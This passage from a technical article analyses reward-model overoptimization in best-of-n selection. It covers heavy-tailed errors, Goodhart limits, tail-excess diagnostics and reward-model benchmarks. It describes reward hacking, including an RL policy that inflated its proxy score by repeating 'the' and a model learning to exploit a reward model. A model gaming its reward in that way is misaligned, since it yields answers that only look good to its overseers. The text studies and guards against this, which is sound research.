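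They also find that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of V. For any other independent error, some two-valued V has a calibration curve that falls somewhere. A tiny heavy-tailed component is enough to change the limit. If the error is Gaussian for all but one output in a million and Pareto for that one, mean quality eventually returns to the base mean, although the effect would be too small to notice at ordinary values of n.

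### The rate of return under a Pareto tail

How quickly does the gain disappear? Let P(X > x) = x^(−ν) for large x. The density then falls as x^(−(ν+1)), and its logarithm has slope (ν+1)/x. At a high score s the slope is small, so e^(λV) is close to 1 + λV, and expanding m(λ) gives

mean quality at score s ≈ base mean + (ν+1)·Var(V)/s.

The second step converts scores to ranks. V is bounded, so at high scores the error does nearly all the work, and the top share w of outputs starts at a score of about w^(−1/ν). Hence

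Q(1 − w) ≈ base mean + (ν+1)·Var(V)·w^(1/ν).

Under best-of-n, the winner's distance w from the top of the ranking is close to an exponential variable with mean 1/n. The mean of w^(1/ν) is then Γ(1+1/ν)·n^(−1/ν), with Γ the gamma function as before, and

gain in true quality ≈ (ν+1) · Var(V) · Γ(1+1/ν) · n^(−1/ν).

With ν = 3 and V equally likely to be 0 or 1, Var(V) is ¼, so the first two factors multiply to 1. Γ(4/3) is 0.893 and 1,000^(−1/3) is 0.1, which gives a gain of about 0.09. The exact integral gives 0.088. The gain halves when the number of draws increases eightfold.

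| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true quality | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Best-of-5 is much better than a single draw here. Almost all of that gain is gone by a million draws.

The formula describes only the decline that follows the initial rise, and it can be inaccurate at small n. Gui and colleagues checked it for Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom, which have the same tail exponent but a bell-shaped center. The true gain was 81 percent of the formula's value at n = 100, 95 percent at 1,000 and 99.8 percent at 100,000. For Student-t errors with one, three and five degrees of freedom, they found that the best n was 5, 11 and about 23, respectively. Tripling the size of the errors lowered the peak gain but hardly changed the best n.

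### Conditioning on a high score

Kwa and colleagues reach similar limits without assuming that V is bounded. They keep only outputs that score above a threshold t, rather than taking the best of n, and study how the mean quality of those outputs changes as t rises.

Best-of-n is equivalent to conditioning on a score threshold, where the threshold is the second-highest score among the n draws. Given that score, the winner is a random base output that scores above it. As n grows, the threshold rises to the top of the ranking, so the limits that Kwa and colleagues prove for conditioning on a threshold carry over to best-of-n.

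Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It makes four assumptions:

- The error X and the true quality V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that for large x the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as one error does. Pareto, log-normal and Weibull tails with exponent below 1 all qualify.
- V has a much lighter tail than X. For some power p above 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

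Under these conditions, the mean of V given U ≥ t approaches its base mean as t grows. The proof splits the possible values of V into regions. When V is small compared with t, the tail of X is so flat that a slightly better output is hardly more likely to reach the threshold, so V keeps its base distribution. V and X are very unlikely to both be moderately large, because with a heavy tail, a high total is more likely to come from one big error than from two medium-sized contributions. The last assumption makes it too rare for V to reach t with little contribution from X.

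Theorem 6 covers the opposite case, where P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a Gaussian. If V also has a finite mean but no upper limit, the mean of V given U > t grows without bound as t increases. This happens because, for any level c, outputs with V below c need an error at least one unit larger to reach the threshold than outputs with V above c + 1. At high thresholds the larger error is vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so among outputs that pass, those with V above c + 1 far outnumber those with V below c. A Laplace error fails the condition because its ratio stays fixed at e^(−1/b).

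### When true quality is heavy-tailed too

With the roles of X and V swapped, Theorem 5 implies that if quality has the much heavier tail, the *error* of the selected outputs returns to its base mean and nearly all of the extreme score comes from true quality.

Mean true quality can grow without limit even when error has the heavier tail. Suppose error has Pareto exponent 3 and quality has Pareto exponent 3.5, so error's tail is slightly heavier. Among outputs scoring above t, the share that score highly because of quality is roughly t^(3−3.5), or 1/√t, which goes to zero. But those outputs have quality of about t, so they contribute about √t to the mean. Since the top score grows roughly like n^(1/3), mean true quality grows roughly like n^(1/6). This growth comes from rare runs in which the winner has high quality, while a typical run gains nothing because its winner owes its score to error.

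When the error exponent is 3, the behavior of the winner's mean quality changes at a quality exponent of 4, which is where Theorem 5 starts to apply. If the quality exponent is below 3, even the typical winner is excellent. So knowing that errors are heavy-tailed isn't enough to work out how much quality survives, at least when quality has no natural ceiling. Tasks with right and wrong answers don't require comparing the exponents, because V is bounded.

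### Simulations

Kwa and colleagues tested these limits on synthetic distributions. They drew V from a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. They drew X from a normal, a log-normal, or a Student-t distribution with three or five degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so that most of the variation in the score came from true quality. They also tested errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean and variance are infinite. They varied n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials at each value.

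With normal errors, true quality rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with log-normal or Student-t errors, quality rose at first and began to decline somewhere around n = 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, where the error had five degrees of freedom and V had ten, quality peaked near n = 100,000, at the edge of the tested range, so the experiment shows little about what happens at larger n. With Lévy errors, selection never helped noticeably. This fits the rate formula, since the Lévy tail has exponent ½ and the gain for a bounded V would fall as 1/n².

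Each plotted mean comes from only a hundred trials. When errors dominate, V varies about as much among the winners as in the base distribution, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.2. That is small enough to trust the overall shapes of the curves, but too large to locate a peak exactly.

Gui and colleagues ran a larger test that crossed three distributions of V with nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. Each of the 162 cells used 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They concluded that a cell showed a downturn only if the drop in quality from its peak to n = 512 was statistically significant at the 95 percent level.

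| Distribution of V | Downturn | Plateau or unclear | Highest at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 or 1, equal chance | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 6 | 31 |

In the main test, where V is uniform, true quality began to fall as n grew only when the errors were Student-t with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, and this happened at all six correlations. With Gaussian errors, quality always kept improving, and with Laplace errors it never turned down. Downturns are less frequent when V is Gaussian because V then has no upper limit, so extreme scores can come from its tail as well as from the error's.

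Quality was still rising at n = 512 when the errors followed a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, even though that distribution is heavy-tailed. The theory predicts that quality eventually returns to the base mean here too, but the factor n^(−1/ν) has fallen only to 0.81 at n = 512, compared with 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom. For any practical n, these errors therefore behave like light-tailed ones.

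A better reward model delayed the downturn without preventing it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of V. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02 standard deviations.

### A controlled proxy score and a vanishing gain

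These results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that best-of-n policies "do not exhibit severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior" when scores are sub-Weibull, a family that includes some heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean an extremely high proxy score with no more true quality than the base model. If the true gain of best-of-n vanishes, its true quality returns to the base model's, so it would seem to fit this definition.

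The two statements concern different quantities. Zhang et al. show that the mean *proxy score* can rise no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), where θ is the tail parameter. Their theorem doesn't cover V, which Gui et al. and Kwa et al. track.

A single example satisfies both. Let V again be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the error have a Weibull tail with exponent ½, so that P(X > x) = e^(−√x). The highest error among n is then around (ln n)². The log density falls there at a rate of about 1/(2 ln n), so the gain in true quality is about Var(V)/(2 ln n).

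| n | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 209 | 0.51 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the proxy score grows slowly and predictably. True quality peaks at 0.64 with three draws, then gradually returns to its starting value. A million draws take a million times as much compute as a single answer and raise accuracy by one percentage point.

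A bound on the proxy rules out the unlimited score gains possible under a KL budget, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement in V.

### Exponential and chi-squared weights

Exponential tilting, one of the other two rules, uses the weight exp(U/β), which is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If the errors are independent of true quality, the weight therefore gives V the same new distribution as if the reward model made no errors, and mean true quality is m(1/β). It follows for light tails that if V has no upper limit, the mean of V under the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero (Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues).

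β can go to zero only if the tails are lighter than exponential, but the theorem as worded requires only light tails. For a Laplace error of scale b, β must stay above b, so mean quality stays below m(1/b), the plateau that best-of-n reaches. Under a heavy tail the weights don't exist, so there is no optimum whose quality we could calculate.

In practice, training on a reward with heavy-tailed error still produces a policy. Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, treating a reward model's score as true quality and adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many "the"s. Later, its answers contained very many of them, and the proxy score passed a billion.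 The outcome depended on the settings, and clipping the reward would have prevented it.

With chi-squared weights, the density ratio is 1 + c·(U − mean of U) for some constant c, as long as the cut-off removes nothing. The chi-squared divergence is then c²·Var(U), and the gain in V is c times the covariance of U and V, which equals Var(V) when the error is independent. Eliminating c gives

gain in true quality = √χ² · Var(V) / sd(U).

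In the Pareto example with ν = 3, Var(U) is 1, so the gain is 0.25·√χ². The formula holds up to χ² = 1, where the weight of the lowest-scoring outputs reaches zero and mean quality is 0.75. Best-of-3 has a chi-squared divergence of 0.8 and gains 0.29, while chi-squared weights at the same divergence gain 0.22. The chi-squared weights necessarily achieve a higher mean proxy score, but they do so by favoring extreme scores that contain little information about V. As the allowed divergence grows, the cut-off below which outputs get zero weight moves into the tail, where mean quality returns to the base mean, so the gain from chi-squared weights also vanishes.

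### When the error depends on quality

If the reward error is independent of true quality, a better output always has at least as good a chance of being selected as a worse one. Best-of-n therefore can't do worse on average than a random draw, and at worst it wastes computation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Best-of-n can produce the strong form only if the errors depend on quality.

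A difference in the *spread* of errors is enough, even if every error is Gaussian and averages zero. Let outputs of quality v have error variance σ²(v). The log density of a score s at quality v is then, apart from terms that grow more slowly than s,

−s²/(2σ²(v)) + s·v/σ²(v).

The spread enters through s² and quality only through s, so at extreme scores the group with the widest spread dominates, whatever its quality. Gui and colleagues prove that mean quality under best-of-n converges to the quality level with the largest error variance, provided there is only one such level. Best-of-n therefore converges to the worst outputs if the reward model's error variance is largest on them.

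Suppose half of all answers are correct and score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Best-of-2 picks a correct answer 61 percent of the time. Best-of-1,000 does so about 22 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random draw, and the rate goes to zero as n grows.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* separates the effect of a second draw from the effect of many draws. Going from one draw to two helps whenever a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. The limit as n grows depends only on which group has the stronger upper tail. These two conditions can disagree in either direction, so accuracy can rise and then fall, or it can fall at first and later climb toward 1 if correct answers score lower on average but vary more.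 A short trial can therefore lead a user to stop too early or too late.

Gui and colleagues simulated unequal spreads in 12 further cells with uniform V. When the spread grew with quality, quality was highest at n = 512 in all six cells. When the spread shrank with quality, quality peaked and then fell in four of the six cells. The peaks came at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The largest drop was 1.94. Since V never exceeds the base mean by more than 1.73, quality in that cell must have ended below that of random selection. In the cell with a correlation of 0.8, the reward model still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not fallen by n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually will.

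Reducing errors for only some outputs can even make selection worse. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with standard normal V. If every output has an independent Gaussian error with variance 4, mean quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is then removed from outputs with V outside the range −1 to 1, the reward model becomes more accurate, and its errors still average zero at every level of quality. But the excellent outputs no longer have errors that can raise their scores, so mediocre outputs with large positive errors fill the highest ranks. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of mean quality at 0, but it is 1, because Gaussian error still favors the best outputs within that range. Removing the error therefore still turns an unlimited gain into a small, finite one.

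What about errors that rise or fall with quality on average? Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, treat the case where V and X are jointly Gaussian. At high thresholds, the mean of V grows in proportion to the threshold, with slope

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but this relies on their assumption that V varies more than X, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.8, the covariance is −1.6 and the slope is −⅓. Each extra unit of proxy score then lowers true quality by a third of a unit on average. Best-of-n is therefore worse than a random draw from n = 2 onward, so a reward model that heavily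 overrates bad outputs can do harm even when its errors are light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which quality V is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and the error tends to be larger when V is lower. As the score threshold rises, mean quality falls to zero, its lowest possible value. They find that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This apparent reversal of the results above comes from measuring optimization by the score threshold. In their construction, changing the tail stretches or compresses the errors without reordering them, and at high scores the errors determine the ranking. For large n, mean quality under best-of-n is therefore about 2/n whatever the tail. They leave open the dependent case in which quality is also heavy-tailed.

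Light-tailed errors should not cause overoptimization if they are independent of quality. Dependence may also explain why earlier experiments with small reward models showed overoptimization, even though Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they sampled. They think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors tend to have features people dislike. If so, a light-tailed score distribution is weak reassurance, because it doesn't show how quality varies among the highest-scoring outputs.

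## Checking a reward model's upper tail before fixing n

The gain in true quality from best-of-n at each n depends on the calibration curve Q, which nobody knows in advance. A user can estimate Q from a sample of outputs if someone can determine each output's true quality.

### From a labeled pool to a best-of-n curve

The procedure has six steps, which Gui and colleagues follow in their experiments on real reward models:

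1. For each of a few hundred prompts, draw a pool of K outputs from the base model. K must be at least as large as the largest n under consideration.
2. Score every output with the reward model, in the same input format that the finished system will use.
3. Find the true quality of every output. In maths and programming a program can check the answer, but open-ended tasks need human judges.
4. Rank the outputs by score within each prompt. If several outputs tie, give each of them the group's mean quality.
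5. At each rank, average true quality over the prompts. These K averages are the estimate of the calibration curve.
6. Compute the mean true quality of best-of-n for every n up to K.

Ranking within prompts matters because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model might score every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard one low. If the whole sample were ranked together, the top answers would mostly be correct, even if the model's scores did not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

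The last step requires no new sampling. Let q_j be the mean quality at rank j, counting from the lowest score, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. If we pick n of the K outputs at random without replacement, the output at rank j wins when we pick it and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 outputs below it. The estimate for best-of-n is therefore

Σ q_j · C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), summed over j from n to K.

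This is the average result over every possible subset of size n, and it is an unbiased estimate for each n up to K.

Suppose a prompt has six outputs that are, from lowest score to highest, wrong, wrong, right, right, right and wrong. Best-of-2 selects the output at rank 3 from two of the possible pairs, the one at rank 4 from three and the one at rank 5 from four, so it returns a correct answer for 9 of the 15 pairs.

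| n | Possible subsets | Subsets with a correct winner | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The overrated wrong answer at the top is in n/6 of the subsets, and best-of-n selects it from every one of them. For small n, the benefit of avoiding the two wrong answers at the bottom outweighs this harm.

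Like the true curve, the estimated best-of-n curve can turn down only if quality falls somewhere in the ranking. A user can therefore look for where quality falls, which in this example is between ranks 5 and 6.

The estimate becomes less precise as n approaches K. At n = K it uses only one output per prompt, so with 500 prompts and an accuracy near one half, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. A pool several times larger than n reduces the part of this error that comes from randomly sampling outputs for each prompt. *Best-of-Tails*, for example, used 4,096 outputs per prompt to study n up to 1,024.

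### Tail excess

Tail excess is the mean true quality of the highest-scoring outputs minus the mean true quality of all outputs. A negative value means that the highest-scoring outputs are worse, on average, than a random draw. Tail excess depends on how many outputs count as the top. In the six-output example, it is −0.5 for the top output alone, 0 for the top two and +0.17 for the top three.

The right width for measuring tail excess depends on how outputs will be selected. A quantilizer returns a random output from the top fraction q, so its gain in true quality is exactly the tail excess in that fraction. Best-of-n returns a random base output from above the runner-up, the second-highest of the n draws. Its gain is therefore an average of tail excesses over different widths, where the width is the fraction of base outputs ranked above the runner-up. That fraction averages 2/(n+1), which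 is 22 percent for n = 8 and 3 percent for n = 64, so someone who plans to use 64 draws learns little from tail excess in the top quarter. If tail excess is not negative at any width, best-of-n does at least as well as a random draw for every n.

### Choosing n on some prompts and testing it on others

A user who picks the n with the highest estimated quality and then reports that estimate will usually overstate the benefit, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Cross-fitting avoids this. The user splits the prompts into two halves, keeping all outputs for a prompt in the same half, then chooses n on one half and measures the result on the other. The user then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

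Gui and colleagues used pools of 32 and made best-of-32 the default. They capped n only if tail excess in the top four ranks was negative on one half of the prompts. The cap was whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half. They then measured accuracy on the other half.

### Why a pool of K outputs cannot test a larger n

The formula for the best-of-n curve stops at n = K because a pool of K outputs contains too little information about the upper tail to go further. The top output in a pool of 256 has a score rank of about 0.996 on average, but we can't tell from the pool whether its actual rank is 0.99 or 0.99999. Best-of-10,000 depends mostly on differences in quality within the top few ten-thousandths of the ranking. Adding prompts makes the estimates up to K more precise but doesn't extend them past K. Drawing from the pool with replacement doesn't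 extend them either, since a larger n only returns the pool's top output more often.

Suppose that one output in 100,000 triggers a defect in the reward model and outranks everything else. A sample of 256 outputs for each of 500 prompts will contain one or two such outputs on average. The defect can change the accuracy of best-of-256 by at most 0.26 percentage points, far less than the sampling error, but it can change the accuracy of best-of-100,000 by up to 63 points.

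### What the shape of the scores can show

The distribution of the scores is only a partial check, but it can be examined without true labels, which are harder to obtain. The simplest tool is a quantile plot, which sets the sorted scores against the values a reference distribution would have at the same ranks. A straight line means the two distributions have the same shape. Against an exponential reference, a heavy-tailed sample curves upward increasingly steeply at the right end, while a Gaussian sample bends downward.

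The Hill estimator reduces the top of the sample to one number. Under a Pareto tail with exponent ν, the logarithm of the ratio between a score and a threshold below it has a mean of 1/ν. The estimator takes the k highest scores, divides each by the next score down the list, s_(k+1), and averages the logarithms:

(1/k) · Σ ln(s_i / s_(k+1)), summed over i from 1 to k.

If the five highest scores are 12, 7, 6, 5 and 4, then with k = 4 the estimate is 0.57, which corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 1.75. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, so here it is half the estimate. A larger k reduces the noise but includes scores that don't belong to the tail. *Best-of-Tails* sets k near the square root of the sample size and warns that the estimator can be very noisy below about 50 samples.

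The Hill estimator also depends on the scale's zero point. Adding 10 to every score in the example lowers the estimate from 0.57 to 0.21. Training on preference pairs determines only the differences between scores, so the zero point of a reward model trained this way is largely arbitrary. The estimate is positive even for Gaussian data, so analysts plot it against k and look for a range where it stays constant.

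Gui and colleagues recommend a third plot, which shows the logarithm of the share of *wrong* answers that score above each level. Wrong answers all have a true quality of 0, so their scores are all error. A curve that keeps getting steeper indicates a Gaussian-like tail, a straight line an exponential tail, and a curve that flattens out a heavy tail, so the plot can show which of the three limits from the previous section applies. It requires labels as well as scores, and it assumes that errors are distributed the same way for correct and wrong answers. Without that assumption, a user has to compare how often correct and wrong answers reach each high score. Gui and colleagues did not use the plot on their pools of 32, which contain too few extreme scores.

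### Measurements on two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues used quantile plots and the Hill estimator to examine two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | Texts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal, with no stable Hill estimate |
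| Starling 7B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Ambiguous |

In the ambiguous case, the tail was heavier than a Gaussian's, and a single outlier in the exponential quantile plot may have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, which would mean a Pareto exponent of 5, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the texts from Llama, since nobody would use random tokens as a base distribution. Even so, a sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000.

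Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed score as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed too. For tasks with right and wrong answers, this follows logically, because the true quality V is never negative and so the error X = U − V can never exceed the score U. If true quality has no lower limit, a very large error can cancel against a very low quality. For example, an answer with dangerous medical advice might have a true quality of −1,000 and a score of 3. Its error is 1,003, but its score looks ordinary. They consider such cancellation possible but unlikely. It requires errors that depend on quality, since an independent error of that size would usually produce an extreme score. It seems more plausible for answers that could do great harm, because a reward model trained on everyday preferences may never have learned how bad they are.

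Even if we correctly concluded that the errors are light-tailed, we still wouldn't know how best-of-n behaves, because light-tailed errors can still favor bad outputs. The Hill estimate and the quantile plots can also change without changing which outputs best-of-n returns, as they would under the power transformation that Zhang and colleagues used in training.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

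To see how often real reward models fail on the answers they score highest, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public benchmark from 2024. It contains about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, short Python programs and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers, and the answers come from four language models. They tested 13 reward models on all five tasks, which gave 65 combinations.

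Tail excess in the top four ranks was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on the programming task. A crude scorer that prefers long answers, included as a check on the method, had negative tail excess on all five tasks.

| Reward model, programming task | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 | 54% |
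| Skywork-Llama 8B | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 | 51% |
| Starling 7B | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 | 39% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 | 46% |
| InternLM2 7B | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 | 45% |
| Nemotron 340B | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 | 48% |

Only Eurus showed a statistically significant rise and fall in accuracy, with the peak at n = 2. For four of the other reward models, selection lowered accuracy from the second draw onward. These four ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so they would have done better with their scores reversed. Their problem affects the whole ranking and can be detected without a close look at the upper tail. Large models can have it too, as the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron shows.

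The result also depends on which language model wrote the answers. With Eurus, tail excess on the programming task was +0.130 for answers from Llama 3 8B and −0.127 for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. Tail excess also changed sign from one language model to another for the other five reward models in the table. A check therefore applies only to one pairing of base model and reward model, and a developer who replaces either has to repeat it.

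The wrong programs with the highest scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13 percent longer and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include documentation, so filtering out malformed code would not have removed them.

### Predicting where a cap on n helps

The cross-fitting procedure gave two tests for each of the 65 combinations. In nine of these 130 tests, a cap chosen on one half of the prompts significantly raised accuracy on the other half. Eight were on the programming task and one on the science questions. Gui and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting which tests a cap would help in. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen test where a cap helped than to one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

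| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Few pairs ranked correctly | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

Tail excess and the share of correctly ranked pairs did about equally well, with no significant difference between them. That is unsurprising when the worst reward models get most of the ranking wrong. The two measures can still disagree, as in the simulation where a reward model ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly but best-of-n got worse at large n. Tail excess at several widths also indicates the values of n at which best-of-n starts to get worse.

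The spread of the scores was not a useful predictor. Its AUC was below 0.5, but the interval includes 0.5, so the data do not show that a wide spread is a good sign either. The test does not rule out every score-based method, because it used only one measure of score shape and almost all of the nine successes came from one task. The result is consistent with the theoretical argument that score shape alone cannot reveal whether the top-ranked outputs are good. Without labels, a developer can check whether a few outputs are likely to dominate score-based weights, such as those from exponential tilting, but cannot tell whether best-of-n will help.

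The caps raised accuracy over always using best-of-32 by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six with negative tail excess. Much of that gain came from turning selection off, because the best n was 1 in four of the six. Gui and colleagues also tried a softened rule that chooses among all 32 answers with weights based on rank, and tuned its strength on half of the prompts. This rule gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the same six combinations, so the caps had no clear advantage over it.

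### The input format can create a bad tail

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems. They kept these answers fixed and changed only the reward model's input. The results below are for Tulu 3 8B, an open reward model.

| Input to the reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 256 |
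|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Answer alone | 58% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Another problem's question and answer | 61% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |

Only the loss in the second row is statistically significant. Replacing the question with the words "[Question omitted]" did almost no harm, which suggests that the missing question does not explain the loss. In the answer-only condition, the answer was also placed in the user's turn instead of the assistant's, and Gui and colleagues consider this change of format an important possible cause. A formatting mistake that looks harmless can therefore turn a reward model that works up to n = 256 into one that does damage beyond n = 4.

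The highest-ranked answers in the failing condition were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer. The overrated programs in the other experiment were longer than other wrong programs, so a simple length correction would not have fixed both problems.

### How far these results apply to newer models

All 13 reward models in the benchmark, and the four language models that wrote the answers, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how common such failures are in the systems of late 2026. With at most 32 answers per prompt, the benchmark may also have missed failures outside programming. *Best-of-Tails* reports that best-of-n accuracy eventually fell on maths and multiple-choice questions as well, in tests with older reward models and up to 1,024 draws.

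The maths experiment included three reward models from 2025, all from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. None showed a significant decline up to n = 256 on competition or grade-school problems, with or without the question. They were not tested on programming, where the older models had failed.

The reward model in Zhang and colleagues' attack experiment belongs to the same family. In the run with a KL penalty, its scores had a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. The tail of a reward model's scores therefore depends on the source of the outputs, and a check on ordinary answers does not carry over to outputs from a model that has learned to exploit the reward model.

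## Choosing a selection rule and a budget

A user with plenty of labeled outputs can measure how well each selection rule performs. Without enough labels, users have to rely on guarantees, which depend on properties of the base model and the reward model that they rarely know exactly. The rules differ in which of these properties users need to know.

### Best-of-n with a capped n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with a policy π*, such as one that returns only correct answers. The regret is the mean true quality of π* minus that of the selection rule. Proxy scores and true quality both lie between 0 and R. The reward model's root-mean-square error on outputs from the base model π₀ is ρ. The coverage coefficient C is the average density ratio of π* to π₀, taken under π*. If a quarter of the base model's answers are correct and π* returns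 a random correct one, each correct answer becomes four times as likely and C is 4. If only one in a thousand is correct, C is 1,000.

Once n exceeds a constant times C·ln(R/ρ), the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R·C·ln(R/ρ)/n + ρ√n.

The proof compares best-of-n with a rejection sampler that approximates π* using the same n draws. The sampler accepts each draw with probability proportional to its density ratio under π*, with the ratio capped at a threshold M. The cap loses at most C/M of π*'s probability, and the chance that the sampler accepts nothing is about e^(−n/M). Setting M to n/ln(R/ρ) gives the part of the bound that shrinks with n. Best-of-n returns a draw with a proxy score at least as high as that of any draw the sampler accepts. Converting that proxy score into true quality can lose up to ρ√n, by the √n limit on the mean error of best-of-n.

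Coverage therefore sets a minimum for n, and the reward model's error sets a maximum. If one answer in a thousand is correct, a pool of 64 contains a correct answer for the reward model to select only 6 percent of the time. If finding a good answer takes thousands of draws but the reward model becomes unreliable after a hundred, no value of n works well.

If we ignore R and logarithms, the best n grows like (C/ρ)^(2/3) and gives regret proportional to C^(1/3)·ρ^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n gives best-of-n a worst-case exponent on ρ better than 2/3. The worst-case regret of any selection rule is at least ¼·ρ√C. Cutting the reward model's error ρ by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts the regret bound for best-of-n by a factor of 100, while an ideal rule could cut its bound by a factor of 1,000.

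They also prove that for every n there is a problem where the regret is about ρ√n, up to logarithmic factors. For example, suppose that all outputs score about 0.5 and that the score is right for 99 percent of them. The other 1 percent have a true quality of 0.3 but score slightly higher than the rest. The root-mean-square error ρ is √(0.01 × 0.2²), or 0.02. Best-of-100 returns an overrated output 63 percent of the time, so its mean true quality is 0.373, compared with 0.498 for a random draw. The loss is 0.125, a little over half of ρ√n.

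For n = 400 and the same ρ, the corresponding problem has a quarter as many overrated outputs, each overrated by twice as much, and the loss doubles. The worst case is different for each n, so the loss for a fixed reward model doesn't keep growing like √n. In the original problem, it stays below 0.2 however many outputs the user draws.

Best-of-n has a better guarantee if π* makes no single output much more likely than π₀ does. Let C∞ be the largest density ratio of π* to π₀. For n of at least C∞, the regret is at most a constant times R·e^(−n/C∞) + ρ√n. Choosing n near C∞·ln(R/ρ) makes this bound proportional to ρ√C∞, up to a logarithmic factor. The average ratio, C, can be much smaller than C∞. For example, if π* gives probability 0.001 to outputs it makes 1,000 times as likely and barely changes the rest, C is about 2 and C∞ is 1,000. On tasks with right and wrong answers, C and C∞ are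 equal for the policy that returns a random correct answer, so a well-chosen cap on n is close to optimal.

None of this determines which n a user should choose. The constants are unspecified, and C and ρ vary from prompt to prompt, so users still need labels or a guess to set the cap.

### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-n, the number of draws determines both how widely the rule searches and how far it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which applies chi-squared weights with a penalty β:

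1. Draw n outputs and score them.
2. Find the cut-off t at which max(U − t, 0)/β averages 1 over the sample. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Go through n fresh draws and accept each with probability max(U − t, 0)/(R − t).
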